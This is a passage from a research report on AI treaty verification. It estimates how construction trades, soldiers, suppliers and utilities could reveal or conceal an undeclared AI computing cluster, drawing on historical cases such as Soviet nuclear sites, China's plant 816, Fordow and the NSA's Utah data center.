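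The picture has advantages too. It shows every outdoor unit on the site, while a pipefitter may have worked on only one side of one building, and an analyst can buy a new picture after the pipefitter has left. But the analyst first has to know where to look. Epoch AI estimates that its directory covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% interval: 30% to 79%), and says it may not know about many data centers under 100 MW. The Blackwell and Vera Rubin versions of the reference cluster are both under 100 MW.

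### Telling an AI hall from a cold store

Excavator drivers and concrete haulers know a building's location and floor area but little about its purpose. At Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of 2,000 square metres per 10 MW, the H100 version of the reference cluster would cover about 26,000 square metres. A slab 30 cm thick would take 7,800 cubic metres of concrete, or nearly a thousand mixer loads, about as much as a warehouse of the same size would need.

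Structural crews see a little more. A Blackwell rack puts about two tonnes on each square metre beneath it, which is far more than an office floor can hold but less than many warehouse floors can. Several storeys of such floors, or roof steel strong enough for rows of chillers, would be more unusual in a warehouse, though a factory could explain both.

Pipefitters have the best evidence because they see where the cooling water goes. In a cold store, it goes to fan units near the ceiling, and in a factory it goes to large machines of different kinds. In an ordinary data center, most of it goes to air handlers along the walls. A modern AI hall has hundreds of identical pairs of supply and return pipes, one pair for each rack or coolant unit.

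Counting the branches can also help check the chiller figure. Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer who keeps notes on large systems, describes the Supermicro racks at Colossus as holding 64 H100s each, with a coolant distribution unit at the bottom. Half of the site's 100,000 accelerators would fill about 780 such racks. Supermicro's *Success Story xAI Colossus Cluster* (2024) shows red fittings on the warm side and blue on the cool side, colors a pipefitter would easily remember.

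Chiller technicians can tell a computing cluster from a cold store by temperature and from an office by season. A cold store needs refrigerant well below freezing, while servers need only cool or even warm water. An office needs little cooling in winter, but a busy cluster gives off nearly as much heat in January as in July. Neither clue distinguishes an AI cluster from a weather-forecasting supercomputer.

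What water engineers can tell depends on the cooling design. Removing 69 MW of heat by evaporation takes about 2,500 cubic metres of water a day, and flushing out the salts left behind brings the total to roughly 3,000, about what 3,000 American homes use. An engineer who knows the daily flow could estimate the heat from it. But dry coolers use hardly any water once the pipes are filled, so a low water bill doesn't rule out a cluster. SemiAnalysis' *From Tokens to Burgers* reports that Colossus 2 combines dry coolers with units that mist the incoming air.

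| Trade | Hardest buildings to rule out | Size at which the difference disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Excavators and concrete haulers | Warehouses, factories | Little difference at any size |
| Structural crews | Factories, ordinary data centers | About 10 MW |
| Chiller technicians | Chemical plants, ordinary data centers | About 1 MW for someone who sees only the chillers |
| Water engineers | Factories, power stations | Any size, if the site uses dry coolers |
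| Pipefitters inside the hall | Scientific supercomputers | Clear down to a single liquid-cooled rack |

The sizes are judgements, based partly on what Koopmanschap and Barten found is visible from outside. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 MW, usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. A cooling tower is unusual on a building of 2,000 square metres, since only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger ones. A 1 MW site can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 100 kW site fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite an image classifier that found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size.

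A pipefitter in a 1 MW room would still see coolant hoses running into computer racks. The state can therefore hide a small cluster from satellites fairly easily, but it needs a few workers who can see what the site is.

### The 2026 dispute over delays

In April 2026, the Financial Times reported that almost 40% of US data center projects were at risk of falling behind schedule. PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines* attributes the estimate to SynMax, which analyses satellite images. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, the report said that major projects due in 2026, including some for Microsoft and OpenAI, would miss their dates by more than three months. Construction executives said they were short of electricians and pipefitters. OpenAI, Oracle and the developer SB Energy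 said their projects were on schedule.

The dispute is a mild test of whether people on a building site can give outsiders information that contradicts an official account. Nobody had a state secret to protect. The companies wanted to seem further ahead than their critics thought, whereas a state with a hidden cluster would want to seem to have built nothing. The executives contradicted their customers' optimism, but they were speaking about the industry in general, and talk of scarce labour helps contractors justify higher prices and later deadlines.

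Their comments could not settle what was happening at any one site. The most disputed site was a ten-building, 1.4 GW campus for Oracle and OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas. Tom's Hardware reported that images from early April showed six cleared plots, with signs of construction on only one. Cleanview, which tracks data center projects, lists five buildings under construction that month and two more with foundations in place. The date of the pictures may explain some of the difference, but a steel erector on the site could have said which account was right.

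They also disagreed about what counted as late. Tom's Hardware gives the second half of 2026 as the delivery date for the whole campus, but Converge Digest's *Vantage Data Centers Commits $25B to 1.4GW Campus in Texas* reports that the developer, Vantage, had promised only the first building by then. OpenAI could therefore be on schedule for one building while the campus remained years from completion. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* projected that the campus would be finished in late 2028, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* found no computing power online there in July 2026. In November, *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) described construction as well under way. The state had just permitted a gas plant large enough for the site, replacing an earlier plan that covered less than half of its needs.

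Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, dispute a related claim from a different data firm. They argue that the firm treated speculative announcements as real projects, and that their own forecasts for 2026 had moved by only about 1% for the largest cloud companies' own sites and under 5% for rented ones. SynMax and SemiAnalysis both sell this kind of data, so each has a financial interest in its own method. SynMax says in *Beyond the Hype* that it can verify delays by showing that nobody has started work at a site. That evidence is convincing for an empty field but weaker for a half-finished building.

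Cooling equipment provided clearer evidence. In September 2025, an executive said that a 50 MW building in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius was nearly finished. Knuhtsen and colleagues saw that builders were only then installing the first batch of chillers, enough for 25 MW, and were still installing the second three months later. When Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, Epoch AI's pictures showed 350 MW of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The crews installing chillers at either site could have corrected the claim, but the corrections came from people looking at satellite pictures. To learn more from site staff than reporters did in April, a verifier should ask about specific equipment, such as which chillers are running, rather than whether the project is late.

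The labour shortage could create witnesses to a secret project. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* lists electricians, pipefitters, welders and cooling technicians among the trades essential to data centers. If a secret project hired 200 pipefitters in a tight market, other contractors would notice that crews had left for a job nobody would name. The contractors could not say where the crews had gone, but they could give a verifier some names to follow up.

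### Going underground

A state can hide the hall from satellites by building it underground, but Baker and colleagues expect that this would take more accomplices. The amount of rock to be removed gives an idea of how many. The Blackwell version of the reference cluster has 72 MW of IT load and, at 2,000 square metres per 10 MW, needs about 14,400 square metres of floor. With caverns eight metres high, and half as much space again for tunnels and plant rooms, the builders would have to dig out about 173,000 cubic metres. That is about 450,000 tonnes of rock, or 22,000 truckloads, compared with 47 truckloads for the racks. If the digging took a year, more than 60 trucks would leave the site each day.

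A crew of 100 digging 15,000 cubic metres a month would take nearly a year to finish the excavation. With a dozen or so drivers to haul the spoil, the digging adds about 110 worker-years. At the turnover assumed earlier, that means about 330 people on top of the 1,000 to 2,000 who would build the same cluster on the surface. The digging rate is a guess, and a state with army tunnellers could do without most of the civilians.

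Most of the diggers would know less about the site's purpose than other workers. They would see a large cavern with a road into it, which could be for a hydroelectric station, a fuel store or a bunker. Scher and Thiergart warn that methods of detecting underground building work may not, on their own, distinguish a data center from other structures either. Koopmanschap and Barten add that seismic sensors have to be near the site, so a verifier can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country. A tunneller's report would mainly help a verifier decide where to put the sensors.

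Workers on the cooling system would understand more. Fans would have to move about 4,000 cubic metres of air a second to remove 72 MW of heat if the air warmed by 15 degrees, several times what a large mine needs. The state would almost certainly use water instead, pumped to coolers on the surface or to a river. Ventilation engineers would still have to provide fresh air and remove generator exhaust. The people who installed the water pipes would know that few fuel stores or bunkers need to remove tens of megawatts of heat all year.

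An existing mine would save most of the digging. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) suggest in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that a state could put a data center in one and pass off the construction as mining. They think an ordinary-looking industrial building would be easier still, because equipment arrives in normal shipments and workers can come and go without raising questions. Baker and colleagues' argument about extra accomplices seems doubtful for a converted factory, which needs fewer builders than a new data center. The argument is stronger for new caverns and strongest for the seabed.

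### Under the sea

An underwater data center consists of sealed capsules on the seabed, connected to the shore by power and data cables. Microsoft ran one off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, with 864 servers and a capacity of 240 kW. The Chinese company Highlander operates commercial capsules off Hainan. Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s would need 150 to 200 MW and 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each. No one is known to have operated a capsule that large.

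Each capsule is a pressure vessel, and only 14 to 17 countries have yards that can build full-sized submarines. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables such a site needs. A verifier would therefore have a short list of firms whose workers might know something. A welder who helped build 80 identical capsules with fittings for server racks could tell a verifier roughly how large the cluster would be, but only the cable and crane crews would know where the capsules went. If the capsules came from a naval yard, the welders would be used to secrecy and much harder to reach.

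Once in place, the capsules are hard to find. Teague and colleagues think that the capsules' heat would rarely show at the surface and that hydrophones would have to be within about 5 to 20 km to detect them. They conclude that a working site could stay hidden, but that building and maintaining it would probably give it away.

Repairs are the main difficulty. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, one about every three hours. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would have one about every half hour. Software can recover from many of these, but someone has to clean or reseat a faulty optical connector by hand. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed in Microsoft's sealed, nitrogen-filled capsule, about an eighth of the rate on land. But the capsule held no GPUs, and nitrogen doesn't prevent faults in optical links. The state could install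 many spare links and servers, or keep raising the capsules for repairs. If it kept raising them, crane crews would return for as long as the cluster ran, and they could report whether it was still there long after the welders had gone.

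## How far military builders reduce what outsiders know

A state can replace civilian crews with military builders, meaning soldiers, military engineering units or security-cleared contractors. It can vet them, confine them to the site and prosecute them for talking. But they still see the same racks, cables and pipes that civilian crews would. How much information a verifier loses therefore depends on how many of the jobs military builders can fill, and on whether any of them later leaves the state's control.

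### Which jobs soldiers can take

Armies already dig, pour concrete, guard gates and drive trucks. An engineering unit with its own excavators could prepare the site, and a transport unit could carry the reference cluster's Blackwell racks in 47 loads without a civilian haulier.

Electrical work is harder to hand over to soldiers. They can learn to pull cable in a few weeks, but designing a substation or setting its relays takes years of training. The US Army's 249th Engineer Battalion specialises in power supply, but its standard generator produces 840 kW, so the Blackwell version of the cluster would need more than 100 of them. Liquid cooling poses a similar problem. A country with nuclear submarines has welders and pipefitters who already build cooling systems in secret, but it may have few people who know how to balance and control the coolant flow to hundreds of racks.

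No army makes its own accelerators, large transformers or chillers. A ministry can order a factory to keep a delivery secret, but the factory's staff still know what they built.

At the midpoints of the crew sizes and durations given earlier for the H100 version, site work, the shell and delivery make up roughly 24% of the labour, power and cooling 69%, and installation and commissioning 7%. If ordinary engineering troops did everything in the first group, two-thirds of the power and cooling work and half of the installation, civilians would do 28% of the work. Troops with strong technical trades might do nine-tenths of the power and cooling work, all the installation and half of the commissioning, leaving civilians 8%.

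| Builders | Labour left to civilians | Civilians, H100 version | Civilians, Blackwell version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians only | 100% | 2,000–4,000 | 1,000–2,000 |
| Ordinary engineering troops help | 28% | 560–1,100 | 280–560 |
| Troops with strong technical trades help | 8% | 170–340 | 80–170 |

The shares are judgements, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. Soldiers could replace most of the civilian workers, but this would reduce what outsiders know by much less, because the remaining civilians are designers, relay engineers and chiller specialists who know the equipment's ratings.

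### Sixty thousand soldiers at plant 816

China's underground plutonium plant near Fuling, code-named 816, shows how much soldiers can build out of public view. The South China Morning Post's *China rebrands cold war nuclear bunker as tourist attraction* reports that 60,000 soldiers worked on it over 17 years. They dug more than 20 km of tunnels and excavated a volume equal to 600 Olympic pools. At 2,500 cubic metres a pool, that is 1.5 million cubic metres, almost nine times the excavation estimated earlier for an underground reference cluster.

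Chen Huaiwen, one of the soldiers, recalled that armed police stood watch outside and that local people knew only that there was "some project". According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile*, work on 816 began in February 1967, but the hard rock slowed digging so much that the government rushed to build another plutonium complex, at Guangyuan. Construction there started in October 1969, and the reactor first ran in December 1973. The government abandoned 816 in 1984, before it had produced anything.

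Soldiers did not supply all the skills either. In November 1969 the government divided the staff of its existing reactor at Jiuquan into three groups and sent one to 816. A state building a hidden cluster could likewise borrow technicians from its declared data centers. A verifier who knew those sites' normal staffing might notice that experienced people had left.

The plant stayed secret for decades, at least from the public. Zhang and Podvig (2010) write in *Project 816* that it did not appear publicly until China opened it to tourists in April 2010, 43 years after digging began. The Open Source Center, a US intelligence unit, summarized Chinese television reports in *Subtitled Clips of China's Declassified Underground Nuclear Facility in Chongqing* (2010), which gives April 2003 as the date of declassification.

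None of these accounts shows what foreign intelligence knew. American analysts could have identified the plant and kept quiet, and they did find other Chinese tunnels. The National Security Archive's *Locations of Chinese Underground Command Centers Revealed* (2012) describes a command bunker in the hills west of Beijing, which the US identified by satellite in 1984 because construction troops were hauling out huge quantities of rock. Four years earlier, it had found another command complex by satellite in Hubei province. So 816 is good evidence that soldiers can keep a site out of the newspapers, but little evidence about whether they can hide one from a satellite.

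### Prisoners, construction troops and Project Wringer

The Soviet Union used prisoners as well as soldiers to build its first nuclear plants. Bukharin writes in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* that at least 15 of the 114 camps in the Gulag, the Soviet prison-labour system, supported nuclear construction. More than 20,000 prisoners were working at the plutonium site near Kyshtym in late 1947, and more than 27,000 at Krasnoyarsk-26 in Siberia in 1953.

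State security tried to control what prisoners and soldiers could reveal after they left secret construction projects. It avoided sending prisoners to these projects if their sentences would end within three years. When a project finished, the prisoners served out their terms in the remote Vorkuta camps, and on release they had to live in the far north or Central Asia. The authorities first let some of them return to central Russia in 1955. Soldiers signed a 25-year promise of silence on discharge, and the security service had orders to rehire them as civilians on other secret projects.

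Holding prisoners for a long time risked revolt. *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*, an essay by Zhores Medvedev in The Moscow Times, quotes the physicist Andrei Sakharov on an uprising at the Arzamas-16 weapons centre in which about 50 prisoners escaped. The authorities then replaced men serving long sentences, who had nothing to lose, with men serving shorter ones. More prisoners who knew the centre's location were then released, and the authorities exiled them to Magadan, on Russia's Pacific coast.

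The controls worked less well on foreigners. The Soviet Union put German prisoners of war to work on its building sites and later sent many of them home. Project Wringer, a US Air Force programme, questioned them when they arrived. *Looking Back*, an Air Force history by Thorne, traces the project to 1947, when Arnold Mysior, an Army counterintelligence agent in Bavaria, interviewed some of the first to return. *The WRINGER Collection*, a guide to the declassified files, counts more than 300,000 interviews by 1956, or about 120 every working day. It says almost all the former prisoners, including common labourers, could remember at least the broad details of the places where they had worked.

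The search for an atomic plant near Tomsk, in Siberia, best shows what such a witness could add. Lowenhaupt recalls in *Mission to Birch Woods* that in 1957 the CIA's usable evidence consisted of a fur hat and three reports from returned Germans. Two of the reports were vague. The third came from a tailor who had worked just north of the city in 1949, fitting uniforms for officers of the military construction staff. He said about 12,000 convicts had passed through a nearby camp's bathhouse within eight days and gone to work behind a fence. His Russian supervisor had told him the area would become an atomic energy plant.

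The tailor could place the site between two villages, though he had not helped build it. A hat from another German who had lived in Tomsk carried traces of slightly enriched uranium. The U-2's best pictures covered a strip only five miles wide, and Tomsk was too far away for the pilot to search, so Lowenhaupt aimed a flight at the spot where the tailor had seen the convicts go to work. On August 21, 1957, the flight photographed a complex of about 40 square miles exactly where the tailor had said it was.

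Lowenhaupt had expected a uranium enrichment plant at the site, but according to the National Security Archive, the photographs also showed a reactor and a plutonium plant. They could not show when each part had started work. Lowenhaupt says that in spring 1958, a defector who had served in a military construction brigade there from July 1955 to February 1956 settled many of those dates. His military service had not kept the Americans from learning what he knew, but his information was already two years old.

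Other builders helped find sites too. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* describes how former prisoners revealed two research institutes on the Black Sea that they had helped build. Prisoners' accounts also outlined the reactor area near Kyshtym and, together with photographs by foreign attachés, led to the discovery of six heavy-water plants. But several prisoners who knew that German scientists had visited an enrichment plant knew it only as "Kefirstadt", after a soft drink popular there. The CIA learned only after the scientists returned in 1955 that this was Verkh Neyvinsk, the plant whose power supply Reeves later estimated.

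The Soviet authorities moved many of these people to routine work for several years before letting them go, which made their information older. The eight years between the tailor's sighting and the U-2 flight mattered less for a uranium plant that would run for decades than they would for a hidden cluster. After eight years, the cluster's chips could be obsolete, and the training runs that worried a verifier would be long over.

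Even a witness who reached the West sooner might not know what a plant was for. *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* (Burr, 2018) describes a CIA source who had been inside the underground plant at Krasnoyarsk-26 in mid-1957. The source reported eight watchtowers and a "tremendous heat" rising from a lift shaft. Regulations forbade the guards even to speculate about the plant's purpose. A soldier guarding an underground cluster could notice similar heat without knowing anything about computers.

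Bukharin finds that by 1965 American intelligence had correctly identified all the Soviet centres that made material for bombs. He gives most of the credit to aircraft, satellites and other technical systems, and says that a lack of reliable sources on the ground left large gaps. The Tomsk case suggests a smaller but useful role for builders, because intelligence agencies needed to know where to point their cameras.

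American intelligence missed a change of equipment inside one of the plants. At Verkh Neyvinsk the Soviet Union started a pilot line of centrifuges in 1957 and finished a full industrial plant by 1964. That year American intelligence judged in an estimate that significant production by centrifuge was unlikely. Centrifuges need far less electricity than the older equipment for the same output, so analysts who knew exactly how much power the plant used could still misjudge how much uranium it produced. A verifier would make the same mistake by assuming that a hall still held old accelerators after the state had replaced them with new ones.

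### Oak Ridge, Hanford and the spies in uniform

The US Army's Manhattan Project also relied on a huge construction workforce, but most of it was civilian. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, the construction force peaked at about 45,000. So many workers quit that the contractor, DuPont, had to hire more than 94,000 people. Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, had about 80,000 workers in mid-1945. Hardly any of them knew they were helping to make a bomb.

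Soldiers can't resign, so military builders can need fewer people whether or not soldiers are more loyal than civilians. The earlier estimate of 2,000 to 4,000 people for the H100 version was based on three people filling each worker-year. If each soldier stayed in post for a year, the same work would take 700 to 1,400 people.

People talked even when they knew little about the project. By the end of the war the Army had investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information. In July 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee was looking into war spending, wrote to a former colleague that the Hanford plant was for a secret weapon that would cause a terrific explosion. Truman had learned this because Hanford was too large and expensive to escape questions. A single reference cluster would be far smaller than Hanford, but buying several billion dollars' worth of accelerators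 might raise similar questions in a finance ministry.

The damaging leaks came from people with technical access. The Nuclear Museum's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* covers two of the best known, Klaus Fuchs and David Greenglass. The Soviet programme used information from Fuchs, a physicist. When the CIA later questioned German scientists who had worked on uranium enrichment in the Soviet Union, Lowenhaupt noticed that their equations, which came from Fuchs's wartime papers, looked familiar.

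Greenglass was an Army machinist at Los Alamos. George Koval, another Soviet agent, was a drafted soldier whose job in radiation safety took him through the plants at Oak Ridge. Both were subject to military discipline, which evidently does not guarantee that someone will keep secrets. But both had political reasons to spy, and neither was an ordinary builder.

These cases are weak evidence that construction workers make poor sources. Germany had too few working agents in the United States to have much chance of questioning a Hanford pipefitter, and the Soviet Union had little reason to, because it had scientists who could supply the design of the bomb itself. A verifier looking for an undeclared building would have more use for the pipefitter than Soviet intelligence did.

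### Military sites attract attention

On September 25, 2009, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Fordow, near Qom. Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about it four days earlier. The plant was in tunnels on a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's ideological military force, and had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. The following June, the UN Security Council stated that subsidiaries of Khatam al-Anbiya, the Guard's construction company, had been heavily involved in building it.

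Using a loyal military contractor therefore did not keep Fordow secret. American officials said they had watched the site for several years before the announcement. The IAEA had satellite pictures of construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Tunnelling at a Guard base would interest analysts who were already looking for a second Iranian enrichment plant. The governments have not said whether a builder was among their sources, so Fordow is stronger evidence that military secrecy can fail than that workers' testimony exposes hidden sites.

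Fordow's timing is less encouraging for a verifier. The plant was exposed about three years after construction resumed and two years before it began enriching uranium. A cluster like the reference cluster would take only 12 to 24 months to build, so an equally slow discovery would come after it was running. However, Fordow's centrifuges needed no more than a few megawatts, and a cluster drawing 86 MW would have a much larger power supply and cooling system for analysts to find.

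A newer Chinese site drew attention faster, with outside analysts discussing it within about seven months of the start of main construction. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that China was building a very large military command centre about 30 km south-west of Beijing. Satellite pictures showed that main construction had started in mid-2024 on about six square kilometres, with deep pits that could hold bunkers.

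A state could avoid this attention by sending soldiers to a building that looks civilian, much as Iraq left Tarmiya without a security fence. But several hundred soldiers at an ordinary factory would seem odd to its workers and neighbours.

Military status can also give a state a reason to refuse entry once someone suspects a site. The IAEA asked in early 2012 to visit a building at Parchin, an Iranian military complex, and did not get in until September 2015. A verifier who suspects that a base holds a cluster may therefore find it hard to prove.

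### The Utah Data Center

The closest match to a military-built hidden cluster is the data center near Bluffdale, Utah, opened by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. It is on a National Guard training site and has a 65 MW power supply. Assuming an overhead factor of 1.2, that would leave 54 MW for IT equipment, enough today to run about 75,000 H100-equivalents in Blackwell racks.

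The Army Corps of Engineers managed the Utah project but hired a group of civilian contractors, for about $1.2 billion, to do most of the building. Work began in January 2011. In March 2012, Wired reported that the contractors building the center had top-secret clearances, and it published the site's power, floor area and cooling plans. Officials had publicly announced the site in October 2009, so the Utah case tests how well a secret agency can conceal a facility's size and condition once its location is public.

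The NSA did a poor job of concealing how much water its data center in Bluffdale, Utah, used. Planners had said the site might need 1.7 million gallons a day. When the Salt Lake Tribune asked for the water bills, the NSA objected that outsiders could use them to work out the center's computing power, but the city released them in 2014. They showed that the center used about 6.2 million gallons in the busiest month of 2013, or about 200,000 gallons (760 cubic metres) a day.

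The NSA's worry was reasonable. At the rate used earlier, 3,000 cubic metres a day for 69 MW of heat, the water bill implies about 17 MW, roughly a quarter of the site's power supply. If the center relied on evaporation for cooling, a billing clerk could have told that it was still mostly empty. The planners' figure of 6,400 cubic metres a day would imply 147 MW, more than twice what the site could draw, so a water engineer who knew only the plans would have greatly overestimated the center's power use.

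The electrical failures became public through project documents and current and former officials. Using these sources, the Wall Street Journal reported in October 2013 that there had been ten failures in 13 months. They had destroyed hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of equipment and delayed the opening by a year. The contractors believed they had found the causes, but a team from the Corps doubted that the proposed changes would work.

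People inside the cleared project disclosed those failures even though they risked their careers, and the failures brought in more investigators, who learned how the power system worked. A hidden cluster with the same faults would have to call in specialists or leave its halls idle.

Much of this could happen only in an open country. A closed state would not announce the site, publish the contract or let a newspaper obtain the water bills. The verifier's only sources would then be a city clerk who knew the water use, a few engineers who knew about the failures, and the power company's staff. The Utah case shows that such people exist even when a military agency is in charge, but not how many of them a foreign government could reach.

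### What security clearance covers

American rules for secure buildings leave more work to workers without security clearances than the phrase "cleared construction" suggests. Intelligence Community Directive 705 and its technical specifications set out how to build a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room where people handle the most sensitive intelligence. Each project needs a construction security plan, and a site security manager controls who and what enters.

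Inside the United States, builders must generally use American companies whose workers are citizens or permanent residents. Most workers don't need a security clearance for general construction, though the agency that approves the building can demand stricter measures. Abroad, the rules are stricter where the threat of espionage is higher. In the riskiest countries, cleared Americans do the work, and trained observers watch the site and inspect materials.

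The rules are partly a response to a discovery in the 1980s, when American investigators found that Soviet workers had built listening devices into the structure of a new US embassy in Moscow. Their main purpose is therefore to keep microphones and other spying equipment out of a building, not to hide its existence. An uncleared electrician who works on the outer parts of a SCIF in Virginia may know its address and power supply.

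A state could apply much stricter rules to a hidden cluster. About four million people in the United States are eligible for access to classified information, so a large country can vet a few thousand builders. Finding cleared people with the right trade at the right time is harder. Liquid-cooling specialists are already in short supply, and time spent vetting them delays the cluster.

### Where intelligence agencies get their computing

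Current American projects show how much even the richest intelligence agencies depend on commercial suppliers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that a chip shortage had kept the CIA, the NSA and other agencies from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified networks. According to The Next Web, a $9 billion plan would pay for federal data centers built around Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, with custom power and liquid cooling. The White House was redirecting $800 million to start buying computing capacity before Congress voted on the plan.

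Judging by the smuggling cases, a Blackwell rack costs about $3.1 million. Half of the $9 billion would buy about 1,450 racks, or 260,000 H100-equivalents, more than two and a half reference clusters. The $800 million alone could buy about 46,000 H100-equivalents if all of it went on racks. Nvidia's sales staff would have a much more accurate figure than this estimate.

Private companies will also run some of the secret computing. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, reports that the cloud company CoreWeave's system will run inside data centers approved as SCIFs. Edwards (2026), in *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*, describes plans for federal facilities with 100,000 GPUs. If those were Blackwell chips, they would provide 250,000 H100-equivalents. The suppliers themselves have announced these projects, though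 the agencies can still keep their queries secret.

A government breaking an agreement would not allow such announcements. It would probably still need the same kinds of suppliers, because designing a new accelerator or large chiller in a military workshop would take years. Commercial firms can also keep secrets, and many have employees with security clearances who work only on classified projects.

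China's best-documented military-linked computing center followed a similar pattern. The Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology designed the Tianhe-2 supercomputer, which went into service in Guangzhou in 2013. The machine needed about 24 MW including cooling, a little over a quarter of what the Blackwell version of the reference cluster would need. The civilian firm Inspur helped manufacture it. Intel supplied 80,000 processors, so the company could have told the US government roughly how large the machine was before anyone visited it.

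In 2015 the US government blocked further sales of Intel chips to the center because it said the center's machines supported nuclear weapons work. The university then upgraded Tianhe-2 with accelerators it had designed itself. As a result, the foreign seller no longer knew the machine's size, but the Chinese factory that made the chips still did.

In January 2024, Reuters found public tenders in which an unnamed unit of the Chinese military sought three Nvidia A100 chips and later one H100. Orders this small reveal nothing about a large hidden cluster, and a secret project would not publish its orders. But the tenders suggest that military buyers use the ordinary market when they can, which brings them into contact with distributors and installers.

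### Where soldiers go afterwards

A state can confine soldiers during construction, but most of them eventually go home. Chinese conscripts serve for two years. If their enlistment dates are evenly spread, half of those on site when the work ends will be civilians within a year, and all of them within two unless they extend their service. Career soldiers stay longer, but an army has a limited number with building skills.

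Military builders sometimes leave the service in large groups. In 1983 China disbanded its Capital Construction Engineering Corps, and about 20,000 of its soldiers became civilian builders in the new city of Shenzhen. Men who had dug plant 816 later complained to the South China Morning Post that many of them had no pension. Such a grievance could give a former soldier a reason to talk, although the published interviews came long after the secret had lost its value.

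The worst arrangement for a verifier would probably be one in which civilian factories make the equipment and soldiers collect it at the gate. The factory staff would know how large the cluster is but not where it went, and the state could hold the soldiers who do know at the site until the AI training is finished. Military builders hinder verification most by keeping people who know the cluster's size from learning its location. A utility's engineers usually know both and could reveal them, so a state that can afford it would also generate its own power.

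| Group | How far soldiers can replace it | Knowledge removed | Knowledge left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excavator and concrete crews | Almost entirely | Location, floor area and depth | Rock piles, cleared ground and truck traffic that neighbours and satellites can see |
| Guards | Entirely | Deliveries and the number of staff | A closed area that local people can describe |
| Drivers and riggers | Almost entirely inside the state | Final address and number of loads | Sellers' and forwarders' records up to the handover |
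| High-voltage crews | Partly | Cable routes and site layout | Equipment ratings known to specialists; demand and address known to the utility |
| Pipefitters and chiller technicians | Partly | Number of pipes and rack connections | Cooling capacity known to designers and commissioning engineers |
| Rack installers and network engineers | Mostly, if racks arrive ready-built | Number of racks in place and how they connect | Faults that need the maker's engineers |
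| Transformer and chiller makers | Hardly at all | Delivery address, if soldiers collect the goods | Number, rating and date of the units |
| Chip and server makers | Hardly at all | Final address | Exact model and number of accelerators |

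## How far cover stories and divided work reduce what workers understand

A state that still needs some civilians can try to mislead them. A *cover story* is a false but plausible account of what a shipment or building is for. *Compartmentation* means dividing the work so that each person knows only what their own task requires. Iraq used both on the Yugoslav builders at Tarmiya.

A cover story can conceal that construction is happening, what the building is for, or who owns it. The workers will know about the construction, but its purpose is easier to hide from them, at least until the specialised equipment arrives. The owner is easiest to hide, because workers handle the same materials and equipment whoever the owner is. The owner's identity also matters least to a verifier, because an undeclared cluster would break an agreement like Scher and colleagues' draft regardless of who owned it.

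A cover story changes how workers interpret what they see, but usually not what they count or carry. Suppose the pipefitter who counted 48 chillers believed they were for a bank. A verifier would still calculate an IT load of 69 MW from that count, but if asked whether anything at the site seemed suspicious, the pipefitter would honestly say no. It is therefore better to ask deceived witnesses for quantities than for opinions. A good cover story can still make the quantities somewhat less reliable, because people have less reason to remember a job that seemed ordinary.

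### The hotel wing at the Greenbrier

The Greenbrier is a resort hotel in White Sulphur Springs, West Virginia. From about 1958 to 1962, the US government built a bunker there for Congress to use after a nuclear attack. The cover story was a new hotel wing with an exhibition hall, and the hotel built and used both.

Many local people realised within weeks that the wing would hold more than guest rooms, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Town That Kept Its Nuclear Bunker a Secret for Three Decades*. They had seen an enormous hole, guards, huge steel doors and daily truckloads of concrete. Randy Wickline, who hauled some of the concrete, later said that "a fool would have known". The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Greenbrier Bunker* (2018) quotes both Wickline and the hotel's manager, who remembered a contractor asking what anyone planned to exhibit in a hall with 110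 urinals.

The amount of concrete alone was a strong clue. The Federation of American Scientists puts it at 50,000 tons, or about 19,000 cubic metres. The bunker has about 10,500 square metres of floor, so the builders poured about 1.8 cubic metres per square metre of floor. An ordinary concrete building might need half a cubic metre, so a hauler who knew the floor area could have inferred that the walls and roof were far too thick for a hotel.

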